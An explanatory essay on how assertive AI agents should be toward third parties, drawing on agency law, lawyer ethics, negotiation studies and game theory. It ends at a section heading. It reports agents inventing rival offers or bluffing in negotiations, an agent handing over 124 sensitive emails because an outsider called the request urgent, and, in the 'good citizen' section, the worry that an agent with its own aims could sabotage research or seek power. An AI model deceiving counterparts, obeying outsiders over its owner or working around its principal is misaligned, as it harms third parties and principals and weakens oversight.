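# How assertive an AI agent should be toward third parties while serving its principal

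## What it means for an agent to be assertive toward third parties

An AI agent is a program or robot that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most agents work for somebody. A delivery robot carries a customer's lunch, and an assistant program keeps a manager's calendar. Both also meet people and other agents they don't work for, and can leave them with less time, space or money. Assertiveness is how far an agent pursues the aim of the person it works for when doing so burdens someone else or meets resistance.

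Suppose a delivery robot carrying a hot meal reaches a narrow door a second after a pedestrian coming the other way. Only one of them can fit through at a time.

Or take a self-driving car that is running out of slip road beside a lane of slow traffic where nobody has left a gap.

The last case involves no physical bodies. A scheduling agent is booking a half-hour meeting for its user, who prefers mornings. The other person's scheduling agent offers Friday at 5:30 p.m., though both calendars are also free on Tuesday at 10 a.m.

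### Who is in the encounter

The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows and whose interests it represents. The term comes from law, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the legal definition, in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. Software does not give this consent, so the legal term only partly fits an AI agent. An agent can also have several principals at once. For example, a delivery robot answers to both the delivery firm and the customer.

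A third party is any person or agent, other than the principal, that the action affects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, makes a useful distinction between the two. The agent should give weight to a principal's instructions, but it should consider a third party's interests without having to follow their instructions. A pedestrian cannot send the robot to a different customer, but the robot should still avoid hitting the pedestrian.

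Counterparts are third parties who knowingly deal with the agent, such as a seller or the other person's scheduling agent. Bystanders, such as the pedestrian at the door and the drivers in the full lane, never chose to deal with it. The distinction is not always clear. A driver who sees the car's indicator and drops back to make room briefly becomes something like a counterpart, while the drivers behind, who brake without knowing why, are still bystanders.

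Priority is a claim to go first or to refuse, and it can come from law, custom, ownership or prior agreement. In the doorway example, it comes from custom. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) presents test scenarios for robots that move among people, including a nearly identical doorway where the robot must wait outside if the human arrives first.

The agent has three possible responses. It can yield to the third party. It can negotiate by signaling, asking or trading before it acts. Or it can press, which means going ahead without the third party's agreement.

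| | Robot at the door | Car beside the lane | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Customer and delivery firm | Passenger | User |
| Third party | Pedestrian | Drivers in the lane | The other agent and its user |
| Priority | Pedestrian, who came first | Drivers already in the lane | Each user, over their own time |
| Yield | Wait outside | Stop and let the traffic pass | Take Friday |
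| Negotiate | Stop and see whether the pedestrian waves it on | Indicate and wait for someone to make room | Propose Tuesday at ten |
| Press | Drive through | Nose in so that someone must brake | Send the Tuesday invitation as if settled |

Robots and people can negotiate without words. In another scenario from the *Protocol*, a robot and a human both stop where their paths cross, the human waves the robot on, and the robot has to understand the gesture and go. A robot may also need to signal that it is yielding, since people are left guessing what it will do next if it only stops. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) presents cues designed for a robot at a doorway to show a pedestrian that it is giving way.

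### What assertiveness is not

An agent's assertiveness is how hard it pushes third parties, which is separate from whether it obeys its principal. The two are easy to confuse because a pushy agent looks like it is working hard for its principal, but a principal can tell an agent to be soft. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, one participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so his agent would have disobeyed him by driving a hard bargain. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a person, scores loyalty (never binding the principal to terms worse than their limit) separately from obedience (taking binding steps only within the authority granted). An agent can fail either one alone, for example by getting a very good price on a purchase that nobody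 authorised.

Assertiveness is also different from tone. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots around two districts of Seoul. When a pedestrian stood in the way, the robots honked or played a polite female voice: "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." Then they held their course, and the people moved. A robot can therefore be courteous and still barely yield. An agent could also be rude but yielding, such as a scheduling agent that replies "Friday at half past five is a terrible time" and books it anyway.

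*Project Deal* also shows that an agent's tone can be a poor guide to the price it gets. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In character, the agent wept over a folding bicycle, offered $55 against an asking price of around $75, and settled at $65. In a parallel run of the same market, the same buyer got the same bicycle for $38 because a weaker model was selling it.

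Dishonesty is the confusion that matters most, since many people assume that hard bargaining involves some lying. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, have evidence that the two come apart. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, comparing agents that worked alone from written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user as they went. With a user, payouts rose by 13.7% on average. Misconduct toward the counterpart roughly doubled, for example threats to go to other buyers in a game that had none. (The count also includes plain mistakes, such as misstating how far an offer had moved, so not all of it is lying.)

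Misconduct, including bluffing, was uncorrelated with payout. When the simulated user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payout disappeared but the misconduct continued. So an agent can bluff without gaining from it, and it can also bargain hard while staying truthful. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side of a negotiation without representing that side's interests, and they allow it to keep information to itself. Under those rules, a buyer's agent may keep refusing to reveal its limit but may not invent a rival offer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining styles, found some models inventing such offers.

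### Two ways to get it wrong

Over-yielding means giving up something that the principal had a right to and would have wanted to keep. A scheduling agent over-yields when it accepts a Friday evening slot even though Tuesday morning is free. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of agents in calendar and shopping tasks, found that current models often settle for poor slots. Most of the harm falls on the principal, but some falls on others, just as a car that will not merge holds up everyone behind it on the slip road.

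An agent over-presses when it takes more from a third party than its principal's claim justifies. The car that makes a driver brake hard does this, as does the robot that goes through a door the pedestrian reached first. The harm falls on the third party, although some of it may also reach the principal. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that pushes too hard for a meeting slot with a senior executive and damages a relationship its user values.

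Whether an agent is too pushy or too meek depends on who has priority, not only on how forcefully it acts. A robot that goes through a door ahead of a pedestrian is too pushy if the pedestrian was there first, but the same movement is ordinary if the robot was already halfway through. We can therefore learn very little from counting how often an agent gives way.

It is harder to notice when an agent is too assertive than when it is too timid. A principal who gets a bad deal can see the high price, the inconvenient slot or the cold lunch, and knows which agent to blame. A pedestrian who steps into the gutter to let a delivery robot pass is not the delivery firm's customer and has no record of the encounter, and the firm still counts the delivery as a success. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats how third parties can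 tell a user that the user's agent is causing harm as an unsolved problem. Cheon and Shin had to stop people on the street to hear from those they call "involuntary contributors", the couriers, sanitation workers and residents who kept making room for the robot. A man handing out leaflets told them, "That thing only goes straight. People go around."

Principals don't always catch the errors that hurt them. In *Project Deal*, some participants had a strong model bargaining for them in one run and a weak one in another. The weak model got worse prices, but participants rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, against 4.05 for the strong model. Of the 28 people who had tried both, 11 ranked the weak model's results higher, even though they could see all the results. Principals still have an advantage over bystanders because they have the evidence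 of an error, though they may not recognize it, while bystanders usually have nowhere to send a complaint.

### A price example

The room for assertiveness is easy to measure when the parties are bargaining over money. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement.

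At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. These gains add up to 40, so inside the zone the price only determines how the parties split that amount. At 80 they get 20 each. A buyer's agent that accepts 98 keeps only 2 of the 40 for its principal, which is over-yielding unless the principal had some reason to be generous. A buyer's agent that refuses to go above 55 gets no bicycle, and both sides lose their share of the 40. Neither agent can see the other's limit, so the buyer's agent can't easily tell that an offer of 55 is below the seller's limit and an offer of 65 is above it. Pushing harder improves the principal's share of any deal but raises the risk of getting no deal. If the buyer's ceiling were 50, there would be no zone and the right outcome would be no deal, which is how *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* scores it.

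A price of 62 is not over-pressing just because it is low, since the seller could have refused and preferred to sell. Making up a rival seller to reach 62 would be wrong because it is a lie, whatever the price. Scores based on price alone do little to identify over-pressing. Microsoft gives a buyer's agent 0 for paying the buyer's ceiling and 1 for getting down to the seller's floor, so a low score can indicate that the agent gave too much away, but no score indicates that it pressed too hard.

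The same ideas apply to calendars, where the zone is the set of slots when both people are free, including Tuesday at ten and Friday evening. They don't apply to the pedestrian. A seller who dislikes an offer can leave with the bicycle, but the pedestrian has no similar way to refuse, because stepping aside is already the burden and nobody asked beforehand what they would accept in return.

### Why somebody has to choose the level

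An agent has some level of assertiveness even if its developer never specifies one, because training produces it. Developers commonly finish a language model by having people rate its answers and training it toward the ones they prefer, and raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes this as a possible explanation for agents that concede too early. The tendencies left by training also differ between models. Among the older OpenAI models in *LLM Rationalis?*, GPT-4.1-nano stuck to an approach that favoured sellers, while GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured buyers.

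An agent's leftover level of assertiveness also varies with circumstances that should not matter. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that model agents were more accommodating when selling than when buying, and that final terms were tied more closely to the opening offers than to what either side valued. Pan and colleagues found that agents made more aggressive opening offers on average when they could consult a user, though in one of the seven games their opening offers were softer. Presumably no developer decided that an agent should bargain differently depending on whether its user is available.

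Telling the agent to be tough may not fix this. Some participants in *Project Deal* asked for hard bargaining, but once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what they earned or paid. Shavit and colleagues suggest a default for when the user has given no guidance, which is to prefer the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. This is better than stating no level of assertiveness, but it is not enough in the full lane, where every way of achieving the goal disrupts somebody. A developer could instead state a weight, λ, for how much a burden on a third party counts relative to an equal burden on the principal. With λ at 0.5, two minutes of a stranger's time count as much as one minute of the principal's, and the agent can then compare the burdens of pressing and waiting.

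The choice of how assertive to be matters more for an agent than for a person because every copy of the agent tends to make the same choice. Pushy and timid drivers partly offset each other, but copies of one agent don't. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, since its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Similarly, if a fleet of robots makes a million pedestrians wait two seconds each at doorways, it uses up about 555 hours of other people's time, even though no single pedestrian loses enough to complain about.

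Shavit and colleagues warn of a related danger, that systems with similar training will fail in the same way at the same moment. A minor example occurred in Chicago in 2026, when several delivery robots from the company Coco rerouted simultaneously as they left their station and clustered on the sidewalk (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). The cause was a deployment error, not an assertiveness setting, but a bad setting would reach every robot in a fleet just as directly.

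## What an agent owes people it does not work for

People have long hired others to buy, sell and argue for them, and the law had to settle how these agents could treat everyone else. Two of the resulting sets of rules bear on AI agents. Agency law covers anyone who acts on another's behalf, from shop assistants to talent agents, and legal ethics covers lawyers, whose job is to advocate for one side. Both put the principal first but also protect outsiders.

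### Loyalty, and who answers for the harm

Courts and legislatures in the United States widely rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) as a summary of agency law. Its central duty is loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Without the principal's consent, the agent may not take a side payment from a seller or use the principal's confidential information for an outsider's purposes. A buyer's agent who tells a seller that the buyer would pay up to 100 breaches this duty, even if the agent does it out of sympathy.

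An agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and it does not excuse wrongs against outsiders. According to a Saylor Academy textbook, an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) on the principal's orders is still liable for it. Suppose a firm tells its courier to save time by riding on the pavement, and the courier knocks somebody down. The courier is liable, and so is the firm if the courier is its employee. O'Keefe et al. (2025) explain that the law developed this way to stop principals from profiting by shifting harm onto others through an agent.

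*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) points out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Anyone it harms has to pursue the people and firms behind it, and may struggle to show which of them caused the harm when one company trained the model, another built the product and a user wrote the instructions.

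Those firms may also try to blame the software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline suggested to a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal rejected. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the case in arguing that agency law should guide software only by analogy, since treating a program as a legal agent could shield the company that runs it from liability. So for AI agents, the rule that agents answer for their own wrongs has to become two rules. The developer must build the agent to refuse unlawful orders, and some person or company must stay liable when it fails.

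### What lawyers may not do to the other side

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which US states adopt with their own changes. Rule 4.1 bars lawyers from knowingly telling outsiders anything false about the law or a material fact. The comment in Missouri's version, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (2007), adds that a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent. It also exempts estimates of value and statements of what a party would settle for, because by convention negotiators do not ordinarily take them as statements of material fact.

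By convention, a lawyer whose client would pay 100 can say that the client won't go above 80. The lawyer can't invent a rival seller, because whether a rival exists is a matter of fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* draws the line at specific, verifiable claims, such as a cost figure. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes an ethics committee's example of a lawyer who misstates a cost per employee, knowing it is only $20. Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than the lawyers' convention requires, since that convention would let an agent state a false limit.

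The word "knowingly" is hard to apply to AI agents, because a language model can produce a false figure without anything that a court would recognise as knowledge. O'Keefe et al. suggest ignoring the state of mind and judging the act, by asking whether the agent made a false or misleading statement while trying to get somebody's property. An auditor can answer that by comparing the transcript with the facts.

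Rule 4.4 in the American Bar Association's *Respect for Rights of Third Persons* forbids tactics with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden" an outsider. This is a low bar, because it rules out spiteful tactics but allows ruthless ones that serve another purpose. For example, it would allow a scheduling agent to send forty slightly different proposals overnight to wear the other side down, since the agent is trying to get a better slot. Arizona's bar accepts that result, and its *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* permits aggressive but lawful advocacy.

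The second half of Rule 4.4 does more to protect opponents. A lawyer who receives a document that the other side obviously sent by accident must promptly tell the sender, even though this helps the opponent and somewhat disadvantages the lawyer's own client.

### A bicycle at a tenth of its price

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain bicycle for up to 700. A small shop lists it at 720 with 10% off, which comes to 648, but the sale price on the page is 64.80. Someone has misplaced a decimal point. The agent can complete the order immediately and save the user 583.20.

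Lawyers have disagreed about cases much like this one. In one considered by an ethics committee of the State Bar of New Mexico, an attorney threatened to sue an insurance company unless it paid $10,000. The company, which had offered $1,400, then sent a cheque for $14,000. The committee thought the attorney should disclose the apparent error, relying on an American Bar Association opinion that a client has no right to take unfair advantage of a copying error that omits an important contract provision. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Need Not Alert Opposing Counsel To Error* (2013), California's ethics committee found that year that a lawyer has no duty to point out a mistake the lawyer did not induce, though a lawyer whose client forbids raising the matter may sometimes have to withdraw.

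Everyone involved agrees that a lawyer may not cause or hide the error. An article from Maryland Courts calls it axiomatic that a lawyer may not induce the other side to make a drafting mistake. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, a draft of the 2013 opinion, distinguishes staying silent about an opponent's mistake from making one's own change to the contract and concealing it. The three main views of what an agent owes outsiders differ on whether silence is acceptable.

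### Loyalty within the law

On the first view, the agent does whatever serves its principal and the law allows, so it orders the bicycle. The shop may be able to cancel, since contract law often releases a seller when the buyer knew the price was a mistake, but the shop has to raise this itself. The view is attractive because the law is public, people can contest it, and a principal knows roughly what the agent will do. O'Keefe et al. argue that AI agents should be designed to follow the law, much as the law charters corporations only for lawful purposes, but they do not argue that an agent owes outsiders nothing more.

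Legislators wrote the law for people, who get tired and overlook things. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which somebody gives an AI all the world's financial data and all its laws, with the goal "maximum profit legally". The predicted result is a stream of new loopholes, some too complex for anyone to notice. A bicycle priced too low because of a misplaced decimal is a small case of this. One shopper who stumbles on it does the shop little damage, but an agent could check every online shop for such errors every hour.

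Defenders can reply that an agent could follow the law's broad standards as well as its narrow rules. O'Keefe et al. quote a draft European code that counts it as lawlessness when a model acts without reasonable regard for people's "legally protected interests". Such standards help, but following them requires the agent to care about a law's purpose even when a loophole would serve its principal better. *Superintelligence and Law* doubts that developers can yet tell such an agent from one that has learned to pass the test. An agent that reliably respected the law's purpose would also be close to the second view.

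### Loyalty limited by honesty and consideration

On the second view, the agent still works only for its principal, but it won't do certain things to other people even when they are lawful. It would tell the user that the price looks like a mistake and ask the shop to confirm it before ordering. If the user insisted on buying at 64.80 without alerting the shop, the agent could decline to place the order, as a lawyer can withdraw. *Formal Opinion No. 80* (1989) describes similar steps for a lawyer who decides after a closing that the other side should have been told about its mistake. The lawyer first presses the client to correct it, and the rules may permit or require telling the other party only if the client refuses.

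The user can object that a human shopper could have bought the bicycle and said nothing, so paying for an agent shouldn't make the user worse off. It is also unclear where consideration for the seller should stop. If the seller has priced a rare model at 300 without knowing that collectors pay 2,000, perhaps a considerate agent should mention that as well.

The second question has a fairly good answer. A workable test is whether the seller, shown the figure, would say "that's not what I wrote" or "I wish I'd known". A shop that types 64.80 never meant to offer that price, while a seller who asks 300 for a rare bicycle meant to ask that much and has only made a bad bargain. In the bicycle case, the lawyers' rules let the agent keep quiet about the collectors. Some cases will fall between the two, such as a discount that a shop applied to the wrong range of products.

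As for the first complaint, the user gives up only a windfall. If New Mexico's committee is correct, nobody has a right to profit from the other side's typing error, so an agent that declines to exploit one is not yielding too much. Even lawyers, who have a duty to represent their clients zealously, have some discretion here. *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics*, a training handout, quotes the professional guidance that a lawyer is not bound "to press for every advantage".

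### The agent as good citizen

On the third view, the agent should look for chances to benefit people other than its principal, even if this makes it slightly less useful. It would report the misplaced decimal even if its user had already bought a bicycle elsewhere. If it noticed the same error on twelve other products, it would mention those too.

Advocates' main argument is about scale. Good people do more than refuse to do harm. A good engineer, for example, also points out a flood risk that nobody asked about. As AI agents take over more work, whether they have small habits like this could add up to an enormous difference. A more speculative argument is that a model trained only to carry out orders may take on the character of someone who cares about nobody, which could lead to worse behavior later.

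The main worry is that an agent with its own aims for society would be harder to control. It would have a reason to work around its principal whenever the principal got in the way, and a very capable agent might seek power to pursue those aims. If a company caught such an agent sabotaging a research project, it also could not easily tell whether the agent was dangerous or had sincerely judged the project harmful. Another worry is political, since a developer could pass off its own values or commercial interests as the public good.

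In reply, advocates narrow the proposal to training habits and simple rules, such as flagging a large risk when one appears, instead of a standing goal to improve the world. These habits would rank below honesty, obedience to the law and human control, and developers would publish them and include only uncontroversial ones. Advocates concede that each safeguard reduces the benefit. They also suggest leaving such habits out of the models that AI companies use internally to build the next generation of models, because sabotage there would do the most damage.

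With these limits the proposal looks much safer, though this judgement rests on arguments, and there is little measurement to support either side. The proposal also becomes much closer to the second view. Under both, the agent messages the shop when its user is about to buy, and they differ only when the user has nothing at stake. Even in that case, a more ordinary problem than a seizure of power remains. A user who sent an agent to compare prices may not want it writing to shops on their behalf and revealing what they are shopping for. The duty of confidentiality counts against reporting the error unasked. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to tell its user about the error and offer to report it.

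The second view gives the best answer in the bicycle case. It protects the shop from a loss it never agreed to, without taking anything the user had a claim to. It also keeps the agent predictable enough for users to delegate to it.

### "They have an agent too"

People who bargain or litigate hard for a living often defend it by saying that each side has its own advocate, so neither advocate needs to look after the other side, and the contest between them produces a fair result. If this is right, a buyer's agent could leave it to the shop's agent to catch the shop's mistakes.

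Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, asks how a professional can have a duty to do for a client what would be wrong to do for oneself. A promise to the client can't create that duty, since a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. The book illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone manipulates and deceives everyone else for their own gain. In Roland, people have the same selfish motives, but each hands their affairs to a trustee and serves as trustee for someone else. The same manipulation hurts the same people, yet everyone in Roland feels virtuous because each sees this as a duty to a client. A market in which everybody sends an AI agent to haggle would look much like Roland.

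Applbaum also argues that those who offer this defence must show how partisan conduct leads to a good result in the particular setting, which is easier for price competition than for misleading advertising. They must then explain why a good system would excuse each act within it, since a society may be right to allow a practice that an individual would be wrong to engage in. According to Jotwell, a review of legal scholarship, many legal ethicists of that generation shared this view, but a second generation broke with them.

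Part of the defence holds. Applbaum finds its most promising version in fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should carry their share of its burdens. A trader who uses a hard-bargaining agent has little ground to complain about meeting one. This seems enough to justify keeping one's limit secret and refusing to split the difference when both agents are competent and free to walk away. It does not justify exploiting the misplaced decimal, because the trader never agreed to lose 583.20 to a typing error.

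### When the other advocate is weak, or missing

Fair play and the balance between advocates depend on the other side having a real advocate. The other side's agent may be a poor safeguard, since people represented by weaker models in *Project Deal* often didn't notice that they had done worse.

A third party's own agent may not be loyal to them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) warns that the companies behind an agent can steer it toward their own interests at the user's expense. Outsiders can steer an agent too. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data because someone other than the owner called the request urgent. If an agent can persuade the third party's agent to work against that party, the third party no longer has an advocate, and the argument from two-sided advocacy does not justify the first agent's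 conduct.

Rule 4.3 in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Dealing with Unrepresented Person* (2007) covers how lawyers must treat people who have no lawyer. A lawyer may not pretend to be disinterested and must make reasonable efforts to correct a person who misunderstands the lawyer's role. If the person's interests may conflict with the client's, the lawyer may not give them any legal advice except to find a lawyer. The lawyer may still negotiate with them. *AI Agents and the Law* similarly says that people need to know a software agent has a principal before they can judge whether to deal with it.

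Something similar would suit AI agents. When the other side has a weak agent or none, an agent can still hold out for a good price, since the seller can refuse. But it should not rely on the other side to catch misleading statements. A retired person selling a bicycle online may not know that "80 is my limit" conventionally means very little in a negotiation, and may take it as fact. Missouri's comment on Rule 4.1 treats partly true but misleading statements as possible misrepresentations, and these matter most when nobody on the other side is checking. The principal loses a little from this restraint, but may benefit from it in a later negotiation where its own agent is the weaker one.

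### Why bystanders get more restraint

None of these defences applies to the pedestrian at the door, who has no advocate, gains nothing from the delivery and didn't choose the encounter. The pedestrian may well expect the robot to keep coming, as people in Seoul learned to, but Applbaum insists that expecting bad treatment is different from consenting to it.

Consent also matters. A seller who freely accepts a low price still gains from the sale, while a pedestrian who steps into the gutter gets nothing in return. So an agent should give a burden on a bystander its full weight λ, while the deal a counterpart agreed to may already make up for much of their burden.

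The economist Rasmusen describes people whom an agent injures as "involuntary creditors", to whom the principal legally owes damages even though they never agreed to deal with either the principal or the agent. But damages cover injuries, not minor harms such as two lost seconds, and the injured person must know whom to pursue. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it studied, and the people affected rarely received notice or had any way to challenge the act. An agent has more reason to hold back when the people it affects cannot object afterwards.

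Restraint means that an agent needs a better reason than its principal's convenience before it presses a third party. The agent can still expect others to give way sometimes, just as people on a pavement step aside for one another.

### Floors that all three views accept

The three views disagree about silence and about unasked help. They can still agree on some minimum duties, sometimes for different reasons:

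- The agent refuses unlawful instructions, and a person or company remains liable for the harm it does.
- It makes no false statement of checkable fact to get a deal, such as a made-up cost or rival offer.
- It does not cause the other side's mistakes or take steps to hide them.
- It does not pose as neutral, or as working for the person across the table.
- It uses no tactic that only burdens somebody, since even a purely loyal agent gains nothing for its principal that way.
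- It does not treat a bystander's failure to object as consent.

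## How to choose between yielding, negotiating and pressing

Honesty, lawfulness and the other minimum duties rule out some conduct altogether, but they leave most encounters open. A delivery robot at a narrow door breaches nothing by going first, and nothing by waiting. It still has to choose, and the same procedure can serve for a robot with a second to spare and a scheduling agent with an afternoon:

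1. Check the floors. Drop any option that breaches one of these duties, however much it would gain.
2. Ask who has priority. If the third party clearly has it, wait or ask. If the principal has it, go, unless the other side is already going.
3. Estimate what each side loses by waiting, in the same unit.
4. Estimate the chance that the other side gives way.
5. Look for a cheap signal or question that would settle the matter.
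6. Ask whether the act can be undone, and who would have to undo it.
7. Refer the choice to the principal if the stakes exceed the agent's authority.

Floors and priority come early because they rule out some options, which the agent then doesn't need to evaluate. The estimates come before the question because the agent needs to know how bad a mistake would be before it can decide whether asking is worthwhile. A robot meeting someone in a doorway has no time to phone its customer, so for fast encounters the operator has to handle the last step in advance, for example by capping the robot's speed near people.

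### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. The robot and the pedestrian at the door play a milder version. Suppose waiting delays the robot's customer by 8 seconds and would delay the pedestrian by 5. If both wait, they lose a second, and then either is equally likely to go first. If both go, they collide, and the bruises and spilled soup are as bad for each side as losing 100 seconds. The table shows the seconds lost, with the robot's side first.

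| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 5, 3.5 | 8, 0 |
| Robot goes | 0, 5 | 100, 100 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. When the robot goes and the pedestrian waits, the robot would lose 5 seconds by switching to waiting, and the pedestrian would lose 100 instead of 5 by switching to going. The outcome with the roles swapped is stable for the same reason. Two strangers can't work out from these numbers which of the two outcomes to expect.

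In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, with the robot waiting about 96% of the time and the pedestrian about 95%. They both wait in roughly nine encounters out of ten and collide in about one out of 550. Both do better under a custom that whoever arrives first goes first. If each arrives first half the time, the custom reduces the average loss from 5.2 seconds to 4 for the robot's side and from 3.6 to 2.5 for the pedestrian. So even an agent that cared only about its principal would have a reason to respect priority.

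If the pedestrian knows that this robot always waits, they will go every time, even when the robot was there first, because they lose nothing by going and 3.5 seconds by waiting. A robot known for yielding therefore has to yield more often. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) calls the extreme case the Freezing Robot Problem, in which people learn to push in front and the machine stops making progress. The paper's answer is Sequential Chicken, a model in which both sides repeatedly choose a fast or slow speed as they approach. Each side becomes more likely to slow down as the gap closes, but there is always a small chance that it won't, which keeps the threat credible.

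Even a tiny threat of collision is hard to justify to a bystander who never agreed to take part. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a near miss could replace it, but that would still mean frightening people to change their behavior. It seems better for a robot to go when it has priority and wait when it doesn't. It will still stop for anyone who steps out when it has priority, so a few people will take advantage, which will delay the customer by seconds.

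There is some evidence that people respond well to this kind of evenness. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each time exchanging messages with a new partner and then choosing whether to cooperate. When they knew the partner was a machine, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

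### When pressing is worth the risk

To decide about one particular pedestrian, the agent can compare expected costs. Call the principal's delay d_p and the third party's delay d_t, and let q be the chance that the third party gives way. If the agent yields, the cost is d_p. If it presses, then with probability q the third party waits, at a cost of d_t that the agent multiplies by its weight on others, λ. With probability 1 − q nobody gives way and there is a clash. Its cost, K, is the principal's loss plus λ times the third party's loss. The agent should press only if

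d_p > λ·q·d_t + (1 − q)·K

At the door, d_p is 8 and d_t is 5. If λ is 1 and a collision causes each side a loss of 100, K is 200. If the robot is 98% sure that the pedestrian will wait, the expected loss from pressing is 4.9 + 4 = 8.9. This is more than the loss of 8 from yielding, so the robot should yield. If it is 99% sure, the expected loss from pressing is 4.95 + 2 = 6.95, so it should press.

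The best choice changes when q is about 98.5%. Few robots can estimate a stranger's intentions that precisely, so near this value it is sensible to treat q as unknown and wait or ask.

Rearranging the rule gives the largest chance of a clash that the agent should accept, which is (d_p − λ·d_t) / (K − λ·d_t). Here that is 3/195, or about 1.5%. The numerator is what the two sides together save if the robot goes first. If it is zero or negative, the robot should wait even for someone certain to step aside. The denominator is mostly K, so a developer who sets K badly wrong can get a badly wrong threshold. If a clash could put somebody in hospital, and K is a million seconds, the acceptable chance drops to about three in a million.

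Soni and Fox show how hard K is to measure. They programmed their vehicle to treat a collision as a loss of 100 seconds for each side, which gives the K of 200 used here. They then had 27 people each cross in front of it 20 times, and found that a loss of 3 seconds best explained when those people slowed down. With 3 seconds on each side, K would be 6, which is less than 8, so the robot should press even against someone certain to keep walking.

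That can't be right for a real street. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a safety passenger could cut its power at any moment. Three participants who forced emergency stops later said they had been deliberately testing that passenger. K should be based on how badly an injury harms the person who suffers it, which can't be inferred from how boldly people act around a slow, supervised machine.

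The rule is also risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 200 as equal to a certain loss of 2. Most people are somewhat more cautious, and an agent can reasonably copy its principal's caution. Copying a principal's taste for gambling is harder to justify, because part of the stake in K belongs to the pedestrian.

### When to ask first

Suppose the robot can pause for one second, which adds a loss of 1, and the pedestrian's response reveals for certain whether they will wait. The robot then goes if the pedestrian will wait, for a loss of 5, and waits otherwise, for a loss of 8. If q is the probability that the pedestrian will wait, the expected loss is 1 + 5q + 8(1 − q).

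| | 98% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8 | 8 |
| Press | 8.9 | 6.95 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 6.06 | 6.03 |

Asking is the best choice in both cases, because a one-second question removes the clash. But if the chance that the pedestrian gives way (q) is below one third, the robot should simply wait, since the answer would usually be no. If q is above about 99.5%, the remaining risk is too small to justify a one-second delay. The question can also take too long: it is worth asking only if it takes less than 2.94 seconds when q is 98%, or less than 1.92 seconds when q is 99%. In this example, a three-second question is never worthwhile, whatever the value of q, which counts against making a robot stop, play a recorded message and wait for a reply.

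Unclear answers also nearly eliminate the advantage of asking. If one apparent "yes" in a hundred is wrong, the robot's expected loss from going after a yes is 6.95. The second spent asking raises that to 7.95, compared with 8 for waiting without asking.

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better an agent expects to do with an answer than without it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have agents ask their users a question only when this value exceeds the burden of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives was to ask whenever the agent's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. Confidence of 98% is plenty for guessing an animal but too little for pressing at the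 door.

Those agents were questioning their own users. A question to a third party also takes up the third party's time, so the agent should count that time, multiplied by λ, against asking. The question also has to be real, which means the agent needs a plan for a refusal. The Seoul robots that announced "let me pass" and held their course had no such plan.

### Acts that can be undone, and choices that belong to the principal

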